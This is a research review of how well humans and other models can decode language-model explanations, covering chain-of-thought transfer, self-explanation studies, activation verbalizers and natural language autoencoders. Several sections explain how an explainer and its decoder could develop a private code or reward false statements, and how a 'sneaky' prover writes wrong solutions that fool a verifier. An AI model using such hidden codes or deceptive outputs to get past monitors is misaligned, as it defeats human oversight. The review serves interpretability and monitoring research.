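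A sensible explanation can still lead people to predict a model's answers wrongly. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no. Raters had checked the explanation against what they knew about Morocco, but they couldn't have used that knowledge to predict whether GPT-4 would apply the same reasoning to the next question.

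The two earlier studies had similar results. Hase and Bansal's users rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a model's prediction, and there was no evidence that users predicted the model more accurately when their ratings were higher. Composite was among the best-rated methods, although it didn't clearly help users predict the model. In the study by Hase and colleagues, crowd workers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer. These findings also matter for the original neuron study, which used people's preference for high-scoring explanations as part of the evidence that its scores were meaningful.

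### People and models reading the same explanations

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* contains the closest recent comparison between human and model decoders. Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of an earlier answer. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers out of 700, which could well be chance. Average confidence rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

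Two language models did the same task and improved far more than people did, the weaker one by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one by about 15. The comparison isn't like for like, because the models read explanations from three explainers and the people read only GPT-4's. The models also had more room to improve. On follow-up questions with extra facts, the weaker model started at 41% and the stronger at 63%, while people started at 76%. A score below 50% on yes/no questions suggests that the weaker model often didn't guess, which people weren't allowed to do. If so, some of its gain may just come from guessing more often.

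Even so, the models were poor substitutes for these readers. Their predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Chen and colleagues' result may have been different because of the instructions. Their annotators, who had passed an exam, were judging what an explanation logically implied, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers could predict however they liked.

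The volunteers' comments show some of what went wrong. One reader noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this as an example of how explanations can distract people, who sometimes abandoned a correct first guess because of a detail irrelevant to the model's next answer.

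### Reasoning traces and activation descriptions

Many recent models write a long reasoning text before they answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text affect later ones. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and checked whether its meaning changed. Eighty people then saw the later sentence with four earlier ones and tried to pick the one whose removal had changed it. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them agreed on an answer, that answer was still right only about 40% of the time.

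The test is harsh, because a reader could follow the mathematics perfectly and still choose the wrong sentence. In one question, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started its next sentence differently. The earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres is an obvious choice, but the model could also get that number from the problem itself. The result is good evidence that people misjudge how a model uses its text, but not that they would fail to predict its final answer.

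Models also have difficulty with the related task of picking out the important steps in a solution. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step changed the probability that a model would reach its eventual answer, by having the model finish the solution 50 times from each point. Two steps in one solution both began "Alternatively, maybe" and went on to suspect an error. One had no effect, and the other raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Language models did better than a simple baseline at identifying the important steps but fell well short of the best achievable score. The text may not contain the information needed to identify them, in which case changing the reader won't help much.

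In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning traces as less interpretable than summaries or later explanations of them. Ratings are a poor guide to how well an explanation helps people predict a model, so this is only weak evidence that the summaries are more useful.

Human readers did much better with feature descriptions in *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of a medical search system. Five medical experts read descriptions of 30 features and judged whether each would be active on a given passage. Their averaged judgements were right for 27 of the 30. The researchers drew these features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result shows that people can use some of the best descriptions, but not how well they would do with typical ones.

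We found no study in which people decode the explanations of natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) instead uses auditing tasks, such as detecting that a model has silently made something up, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a surrogate model as the reader. We don't know whether a person could match an NLA explanation to the right activation or use it to predict what the model does next.

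### Training solutions for a weaker reader

Researchers can also train a model to write text that others can check, rather than test its explanations afterwards. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with solutions to school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They use "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is correct. A legible solution doesn't have to show how the model actually found its answer.

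They first trained a model, the prover, only to get correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and human judges became slower and less accurate at checking them. Their alternative adds a much smaller model, the verifier, trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In its helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that do. Each new round trains the verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, so it gradually becomes harder to fool.

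The sneaky solutions can be subtle. In one, two flatmates need enough paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and puts each flatmate's share of the cost at $100. The correct result is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each should pay $75. The rest of the solution is fine, so a hurried reader could easily accept it.

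To test the helpful solutions on people, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds for each. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. The prover trained only for correctness was still more accurate, so keeping solutions legible meant giving up some accuracy.

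Training went well when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computation used to train them. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover this similar to its verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes, which would be a reason to avoid self-decoding as a training signal. They can't rule out that badly chosen training settings caused the result, and their human data on this point come from a ten-judge pilot that they describe as potentially flawed.

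The successful verifiers were weaker models from the same GPT-4 family as the prover, so people could benefit without an unrelated verifier, at least for school mathematics. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) builds on the idea of a weaker reader by testing whether a weaker model can continue a stronger one's partial reasoning.

### The limits of human decoders

Cost is the most obvious limit on using people to make predictions. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) paid crowd workers 5 cents, plus a 1-cent fee, for each 15-second judgement of a neuron description. At that rate, if each prediction took a minute, it would cost about $300,000 to have people make the 1.26 million predictions that Mayne and colleagues collected from models.

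This keeps samples small. Hase and Bansal collected about 200 predictions per method, which gave margins of error of around 9 points. Reducing the margins to 2 points would take about twenty times as many predictions. Human studies of the usual size can therefore detect large effects, but not an advantage as small as the 1.7 to 4.3 points that Mayne and colleagues measured for self-written explanations.

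The people in these studies are also unusual. Hase and Bansal recruited students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, Chen and colleagues admitted only annotators who got at least 9 of 11 exam questions right, and Kirchner and colleagues dropped four judges who did no better than chance. Ordinary users may well do worse, though education and experience with AI made no difference in the study by Levy and colleagues.

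Finally, people predict using their own background beliefs, which may differ from the model's. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, and is then asked whether pigs can. A person who knows that pigs are omnivores will predict "yes". If the model wrongly believes that pigs are not omnivores, it will answer "no", which is consistent with its explanation. Chen and colleagues, who devised this example, told their annotators to rely on human knowledge anyway, because finding out what the model believes about every question would take too long. The explanation then scores lower because of a false belief that it doesn't mention. A copy of the model would share that belief and predict correctly, so the person's lower score here reflects missing background knowledge rather than a private code.

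## Chain-of-thought and self-explanations read by other models

To test whether copies of a model decode its explanations better than other models do, an experiment should give both the same explanations. Few experiments do exactly that. Many comparisons between "same model" and "different model" instead keep the decoder the same and change which model writes the explanation, or which model's behaviour the decoder has to predict.

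### Writer, target and reader

Suppose GPT-5.2 judges that an employee will soon leave a company, and explains why. Gemini reads the explanation and predicts GPT-5.2's answer about a slightly different employee. GPT-5.2 is both the writer of the explanation and its target, meaning the model the explanation is about. Gemini is the reader. An experimenter can change the writer, the target or the reader without changing the others.

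| Change | Example | What a difference in score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | Claude writes the explanation, and Gemini still predicts GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 knows something about its own decisions that Claude doesn't, or one of them writes better explanations |
| Target | Gemini uses GPT-5.2's explanation to predict Claude | Part of the explanation applies only to GPT-5.2 |
| Reader | A copy of GPT-5.2 reads the explanation instead of Gemini | The explanation's value depends on who reads it |

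Only the comparison that changes the reader tests self-decoding directly. If GPT-5.2 and its copies shared a private code, the other two comparisons would not detect it, because Gemini is the only reader in both.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before answering, and markers separate it from the final answer. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took the reasoning one model had written about a problem and had a separate model delete any explicit statement of the answer. They then put the edited reasoning between another model's markers, as though that model had written it, and let that model answer.

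They tried this with five models on 100 medical calculations and 100 puzzles in which the model works out an instruction from examples. Their main measure, consistency, is how often different models reach the same answer. With shared reasoning, consistency rose from a baseline of 25% to 66% on the medical calculations, and from 54% to 62% on the puzzles.

Some of this was agreement on a wrong answer, even where the reasoning never mentioned that answer. High consistency therefore means that the reasoning affects readers' answers, not that it is sound. Deleting the stated answer also doesn't remove every clue to it. If reasoning about a patient's body mass index ends with "70 / 1.75²", any reader can finish the calculation.

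Consistency is an average over pairs of readers, so it doesn't show whether the writer had an advantage. The table allows that comparison by giving the percentage of medical calculations that models got right after reading each writer's reasoning. The averages leave out the smallest model, Nemotron 1.5B, because it was the weakest reader of every other model's reasoning.

| Writer of the reasoning | Writer as reader | Average of the other readers |
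|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43 | 43 |
| DAPO-Qwen 32B | 41 | 40 |
| QwQ 32B | 38 | 38 |
| OpenThinker 7B | 24 | 26 |
| Nemotron 1.5B | 14 | 26 |

Models had no clear advantage in reading their own reasoning. With 100 problems, a gap of one or two points is too small to be meaningful, and Nemotron did much worse with its own reasoning than the larger models did with it. At least three of the five models belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, so some of the models reading the reasoning were related to the models that wrote it. But GPT-OSS comes from OpenAI, and its reasoning raised OpenThinker's score from 18% with no reasoning to 44%, so OpenThinker could use that reasoning even if GPT-OSS wrote it in a private code.

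Pal and colleagues also tried to produce reasoning that depends less on any one model. In their sentence-level ensembling, two or more models each propose three continuations of up to 15 tokens. Another model, the evaluator, picks the least surprising one, and the process repeats until the reasoning is complete. This produced the most consistent answers, but the readers' average accuracy was 38% to 40%, about the same as with GPT-OSS's reasoning alone (39%). Picking unsurprising continuations should filter out one model's quirks, but it won't filter out a mistake that all the models are likely to make. Pal and colleagues warn that their approach may fail when models share a bias.

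Consistency can also improve without accuracy. After a small DeepSeek model was trained on the medical problems, its reasoning brought other models into agreement more often (39% of the time, up from 11%), but those models were right about as often as before (29%, compared with 30%).

Some evidence suggests that people prefer reasoning that transfers well. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated reasoning from four sources, and their ratings correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. Four sources is very few for a correlation, though. Another limitation is that the participants rated how well they understood the reasoning but didn't have to use it. Such ratings have been a poor guide to whether explanations help people predict a model.

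### Using the same reasoning to predict a different model

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small models questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without the reasoning that a model had written about the first. Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions and counted a prediction as right only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

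Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama by 24.0 percentage points, and predictions of Qwen and Mistral by an average of 18.2. The difference of 5.8 points is not a reliable measure of how much of the reasoning is specific to Llama, because predictions of Qwen and Mistral improved less even with those models' own reasoning, by 22.3 and 18.4 points.

| Whose reasoning GPT-5-mini read | Whose answers it predicted | Gain in percentage points |
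|---|---|---|
| Llama's | Llama's | 24.0 |
| Llama's | Qwen's and Mistral's (average) | 18.2 |
| Each model's own | Qwen's and Mistral's (average) | 20.3 |

Comparing the last two rows is fairer because they have the same targets. Qwen's and Mistral's own reasoning was only about 2 points more helpful than Llama's, so Llama's reasoning provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

Most of that benefit seems to come from information about the passage. In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that a model would give a date for the founding of the "Office of Eastern Medicine". It then read in the reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine, and correctly changed its prediction to no answer. Any careful reader of the passage could have pointed this out without knowing anything about the model.

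GPT-5-mini read all of these explanations, so the results don't test self-decoding. Hong and Roth also tried DeepSeek-R1 as a second reader of Llama's explanations, and the gain from Llama's reasoning fell from 24.0 to 17.9 points. Switching readers made as much difference as switching the target, even though neither reader is a Llama model. A six-point drop with a new reader is therefore not, on its own, evidence of a private code.

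Using a reader and writer from the same company didn't help much either. Hong and Roth used a separate method to find the sentence in the passage that most influenced Llama's answer. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template gained 16.9 points. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the selected evidence, the gain was only 1.7 points, although the reader was also an OpenAI model. Any wording habits the two share didn't make up for the information lost in paraphrasing.

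### Changing the writer

Mayne and colleagues varied the writer by swapping explanations between model families, and found that self-written explanations had a small advantage. One of their examples shows a possible reason. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had joined, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. For a second employee, who was better educated and had been there longer, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five decoders predicted each model's answer correctly from that model's own explanation, and incorrectly from the other model's.

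The advantage can't come only from consulting earlier reasoning, because it remained when Mayne and colleagues turned reasoning off and swapped explanations between Claude and GPT-5.2. It was 3.4 percentage points for Claude and 8.9 (with a margin of error of about 4) for GPT-5.2.

GPT-5.2 could have produced this result without examining how it had reached its answer. If a model emphasizes length of service when it judges employees, it may also do so when it writes about them, since the same weights produce both. Its explanations would then fit its own behaviour better than Claude's explanations would. Comparing writers can show that self-written explanations carry extra information, but not how that information got there.

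The study also includes some true self-decoding, because four of the five decoders were among the 18 models that wrote explanations. Mayne and colleagues compared the decoders by eye, using charts. Gemma seemed to do somewhat better with explanations from its own family, the OpenAI decoders showed no such pattern, and Gemini did relatively poorly with Gemini explanations. The comparison could easily have missed a small effect, but it would probably have revealed a large, general benefit from reading explanations by models in the same family. Dropping any one decoder also made little difference to the ranking of the 18 models.

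### Privileged access to activations

The most ambitious claims about privileged access concern internal states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

One experiment used features of Llama 3.1 8B, which are directions in its activation space. The researchers fed each feature into an explainer as though it were a word, and trained the explainer to produce a known description of it. The first column of results shows how closely new descriptions matched the known ones, as judged by a language model. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations, which the explainers had not trained on, scored with a simulator. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

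| Explainer | Match to known descriptions | Simulator score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with prior alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without it | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The target did better than Qwen, but its close relatives did about as well as the target. Performance seems to depend on whether the explainer's activations encode information in a similar way to the target's. The results for the 70B model support this. Its score on whole activations nearly tripled with "prior alignment", which means that the researchers first trained a layer to convert the target's activations into the 70B model's format.

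*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same objection to this kind of evidence. A model works in its own format by construction, while any other model must first learn to translate it. This advantage needn't involve introspection.

If translation is the obstacle, more training in translation should help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system in which one model learns to answer questions about a text from another model's activation, without seeing the text. The system first learned to reconstruct text from activations, then trained on about 950,000 question–answer pairs. The paper calls using a model on its own activations "self-decoding", but this changes only which model writes the answers, because no decoder then has to recover anything from them.

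When reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama itself scored 0.379 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers. Qwen3 4B, with half as many parameters, scored 0.369, and Qwen3 14B scored 0.388. Models usually did a little better on their own activations, but the researchers describe the results for own and other models' activations as largely comparable. One model can therefore learn to read another's activations about as well as the other model can, at least for questions about what the text said. These questions don't test whether the reading model can explain how the original model uses that information.

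Two more experiments in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* come closer to that. In the first, the researchers partly replaced a model's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and an explainer predicted the effect on the answer. Qwen3 8B predicted 64.0% of its own outcomes exactly, compared with 54.1% for Llama. A version of the Qwen explainer that never received the inserted activation still got 59.9%, so more than half of Qwen's advantage didn't depend on reading the activation.

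In the second experiment, the target answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicted what the target would say without the hint. Qwen predicted its own answers correctly 83.4% of the time, and Llama predicted Qwen's correctly 58.1% of the time. With Llama as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. The explainer received only text. An explainer that started as a copy of Qwen can ignore the hint, answer the question, and report the result. Llama can do the same, but it will get Llama's answer. Qwen's advantage is real and could be useful, but it may only require the explainer to answer questions as Qwen does.

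### Verbalizers that report their own knowledge

*Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against taking descriptions of activations at face value. The paper studies verbalizers, models that turn a target model's activations into text. Its first experiment used a benchmark from earlier work, in which the target reads a text about, say, the United States and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations.

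When Llama was both target and verbalizer, the trained verbalizer was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw the original text but no activations. With Ministral, the text-only copy did better than the verbalizer, 68% to 61%. A verbalizer could do well on this benchmark by working out that the text was about the United States and then recalling the currency from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that this was feasible by training a model to reconstruct the input from the activations. When this model had the activations for the whole text, answers based on its reconstructions were about as accurate as the verbalizer's on most tasks.

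To find out whether the verbalizers were using the target's knowledge or their own, the researchers gave the target knowledge that the verbalizers lacked by training it on biographies of made-up people. The biographies included each person's country, favourite food and favourite board game. In one version, these facts fitted what one might guess from the person's name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and in a third, they invented both the names and the facts.

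The trained verbalizer named the right board game for 42% of people in the first version, 1% in the second and none in the third. In the shuffled version, verbalizers did better when Li and colleagues scored them against the original facts, which the target had never learned, so the verbalizers were evidently guessing from the names.

The activations held information about the target that the verbalizer didn't report. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, identified facts in the third version 25% of the time, where chance was 10%. The verbalizer scored zero, even after Li and colleagues trained it on the same invented world. The probe's result shows that the information was there, although comparing the two scores is a little unfair, because the probe chose from a short list and had trained on this exact task, while the verbalizer had to produce the answer in its own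 words.

The verbalizer and target in these experiments started out as closely related versions of one model, and the problem showed up only because Li and colleagues made their knowledge diverge. If the two had known the same facts, a verbalizer that ignored everything except the person's name would still have answered correctly about the target. In that situation, researchers can't use a same-model test to determine whether the verbalizer is reading the target or remembering the facts itself.

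### Telling self-knowledge from resemblance

A better test is to change the target model and see whether its explanations change too. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that training a model on explanations of its original behaviour also changed how it behaved. The model's explanations then fitted its new behaviour better than its original behaviour.

To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a second model to explain the first model's new behaviour. The second model matched 78.5% of the correct explanations, the same as the first model had managed for the original behaviour, but less than the first model managed for its own new behaviour. This is good evidence that a model's explanations can depend on its current behaviour and not just on what it learned from examples. The model could still be producing these explanations by working out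 what it would do, as in the experiment with hints.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a wider range of behaviour. They used an automated investigator to find odd behaviour in real conversations and test its causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't been trained on. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that this involves privileged access, and the models may have learned what tends to affect language models in general. Training a different model on the same results would help to distinguish these two explanations.

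Other findings are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes one by Song and colleagues in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also a survey, reports that models predicted their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models'.

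Models probably have some knowledge about themselves that others lack, mostly about what they would do in a given situation. There is much less evidence that they can report how they arrive at an answer. An advantage is most likely to reflect self-knowledge when unrelated readers benefit from it, as in the study by Mayne and colleagues, and when the explanations change when the model does. It is more likely to be an artefact when closely related models do just as well, when the input alone is enough, or when it disappears once the writer and target have different knowledge.

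GPT-5.2's ability to work out what it would do can help it write an explanation containing information that other readers lack. A copy of GPT-5.2 that has to predict GPT-5.2's view of the second employee can use the same ability to read the file and make the judgement itself, so it can get the right answer even if the explanation is worthless. Subtracting the copy's accuracy without the explanation removes the most obvious part of this benefit. But an explanation that merely reminds the copy which considerations it usually gives weight to would still get credit, although it might mean little to other readers.

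## Natural language autoencoders, where copies of one model write and decode

GPT-4 wrote its neuron explanations before they were tested by decoding. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses the decoding test as its training signal, so the model that writes the explanations learns to write whatever its decoder can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in May 2026. They had used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before those models were released.

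### The round trip

An NLA needs three copies of one language model. The first is the target, whose weights never change. The researchers feed it text and record its activation at one position in the text and one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model. They scale all activations to the same length, so the NLA has to recover only their directions.

The verbalizer, a complete copy of the target, turns the activation into text. The researchers give it a fixed prompt to describe the activation, which they insert at a placeholder as though it were a word. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total.

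The reconstructor reads the explanation and turns it back into an activation. It is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that the original activation came from. A small trained conversion step turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

One of the texts was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, the explanation of Opus 4.6's activation described a comic verse about an animal and predicted that it would end with "rabbit". The reconstructor received only that explanation.

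If h is the activation, z the explanation and R(z) the reconstruction, the training error is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares L with V, the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / V.

If V is 0.50 and L is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A reconstructor with no explanation could do no better than V, so FVE corrects for the most basic kind of guessing, much as the baseline-adjusted gain does for predictions of behaviour.

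### Why the text need not be readable or true

Each training step updates both the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by regression, in which small changes to its weights bring its output closer to the correct activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a series of separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

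A private code could start by accident. Suppose the verbalizer happens to write "umbrella" slightly more often for activations about rabbits than for others. The reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's text, so it starts to associate "umbrella" with rabbits. Explanations of rabbit activations that contain the word then produce slightly better reconstructions, and the verbalizer earns more reward for using it. After enough rounds, the two models could be using "umbrella" to mean rabbits, though no other reader would understand it that way.

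False statements can earn reward in the same way. Training also compares each explanation with a single activation, so it never requires the text to rule anything out, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out.

Another shortcut is to copy the input. The reconstructor starts with the same layers that produced the activation from the original text, so if an explanation quotes that text, the reconstructor can partly repeat the calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some word-for-word quotation, but the explanations can't reproduce the whole input because the training texts were longer than 500 tokens.

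A copy of the target model can evidently reach a respectable FVE from a short quotation, which would tell a person only what the model had just read. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that read the activations at 12 consecutive positions scored about 0.8, and its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text. Their standard NLA copied only 2.8, so quotation probably accounts for less of its score.

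### The warm start and the penalty for drifting

In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialized both halves of the autoencoder as copies of the target model. The verbalizer had never been given an activation in place of a word, and training was unstable. Some runs degenerated into garbled text even though FVE increased, so the two halves were communicating better through text that had become useless to people.

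The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts cut off at random points and described the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude saw only the text, never the activations, so its summaries are educated guesses about what the target was doing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that it introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries survives the rest of training, so when an NLA explanation sounds like a train of thought, that is partly because Claude was asked to imagine one. The warm start doesn't have to be accurate for the round trip to work. In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*,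 Zhang and Turner (2026) had Claude write false summaries instead, and the finished NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary version.

After the warm start, the verbalizer's reward has two parts:

reward = −log ‖h − R(z)‖² − β × KL.

The first part rewards good reconstructions. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start, as Šekrst and Geld explain. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for this change.

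Suppose that after the warm start, the verbalizer had a 1 in 10,000 chance of writing "umbrella" at some point in an explanation. Raising this to 1 in 2 would add about 3.9 to the KL term. If it was equally likely to write "concerns" or "describes", always choosing "concerns" would add only about 0.7. The penalty discourages gibberish, but it does much less to prevent a code that relies on choosing between ordinary words. It also doesn't measure truth, so a false detail adds no extra penalty if it is the sort of thing Claude might have written.

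In Anthropic's own tests, rewording the finished explanations lowered FVE only slightly, so exact wording probably carried little of the score.

### What the finished NLAs score

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount, so each further gain took more steps than the last. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

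Outside researchers have reached similar scores. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and got an FVE of about 0.75. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, trained an NLA for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The NLA's FVE rose from 0.50 after the warm start to 0.63, but it was only 0.30 on the reasoning that Qwen writes before answering maths problems. The training texts were web pages and chats, so an NLA's headline score may not apply to the text an auditor most wants to study.

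### Chalnev's version and the retrieval test

Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, published two months before Anthropic's version. Chalnev's verbalizer and reconstructor were both fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. The warm-up used predictions of nearby words and questions about activations instead of summaries by Claude, and the penalty was for drifting from the original Qwen model.

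To check whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev took 1,000 activations, had the verbalizer describe each one, and turned each description back into an activation. In 95.7% of cases, the reconstructed activation was closer to its own original than to any of the other 999. In Chalnev's view, this "mostly confirms that the cycle is working" rather than showing that the descriptions are good.

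In one example, the original text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Few of the other 999 activations are likely to involve a woman giving away a number of objects, so a description like this could easily pick out the right one even with the wrong name and objects.

The descriptions also left out information that was in the activations. When GPT-5 used the descriptions to judge whether film reviews were positive, it was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 88.5% for a probe trained on the activations. On multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe could always recover the answer's first digit, but the descriptions contained it only 52% of the time. The probes had the advantage of training on each specific question, but their results still show that the missing information was available.

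Chalnev attributes part of the problem to self-decoding. Because the reconstructor is a fine-tuned copy of the original model, the verbalizer can do well by guessing the text that preceded the activation. Chalnev suggests trying a different kind of reconstructor, but isn't sure it would help.

### Tests with known answers

Researchers seldom know everything an activation contains, but they can set up cases where they know some of it. In one of Anthropic's five tests of this kind, the target read about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marked the right answer or always marked a wrong one, and the explanation should reveal which.

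Results on all five tests improved as FVE rose during training, though some of the gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86% on a classification test, so nearly all of its ability on that test came from the warm start rather than from learning to reconstruct activations.

FVE matches the test results less well across models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best results on four of the five tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that this is hard to interpret because each NLA reconstructs a different model's activations. Opus 4.6 is the more capable model, and its activations may contain more of the tested information while being harder to reconstruct in full. Whatever the reason, a higher FVE on one model doesn't mean that its explanations are more informative than another's.

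Lek and colleagues tested whether an unrelated model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could use the explanations. Given explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, DeepSeek picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. DeepSeek had not trained with either half of the NLAs, so these explanations must convey a good deal in ordinary language. The test doesn't rule out extra information in a private code, because DeepSeek was answering questions rather than rebuilding activations.

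Knowing the general topic is often enough to pick a continuation, so Lek and colleagues also used pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They divided the probability DeepSeek gave the correct answer when it had the right explanation by the probability it gave when it had the other text's explanation. In their own NLAs, the typical ratio grew from 2–3 after the warm start to 3–11 within a few hundred training steps. Reconstruction training therefore added specific information, but unsupported claims also became more common.

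Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model that read the original text would probably do well on all of Anthropic's tests. Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model can't easily report from the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when reading NLA explanations than when reading the document itself. The reader was an ordinary copy of Qwen in both conditions, so background knowledge it shared with the verbalizer can't easily explain the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 read the document and did much better than Qwen did in either condition, so the text did contain the clues.

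Across 12 training runs, scores on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or which mathematical technique Qwen might have used. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful to the reconstructor.

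### Steering a model with edited explanations

If an explanation captures something the target uses, then editing it should allow researchers to change the target's behaviour in a predictable way. On the couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed every word connected with the rabbit rhyme to a mouse equivalent, including "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two, Δ, to the target's own activation at the line break:

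h → h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. This worked about half the time, with lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other lines were odd or incoherent.

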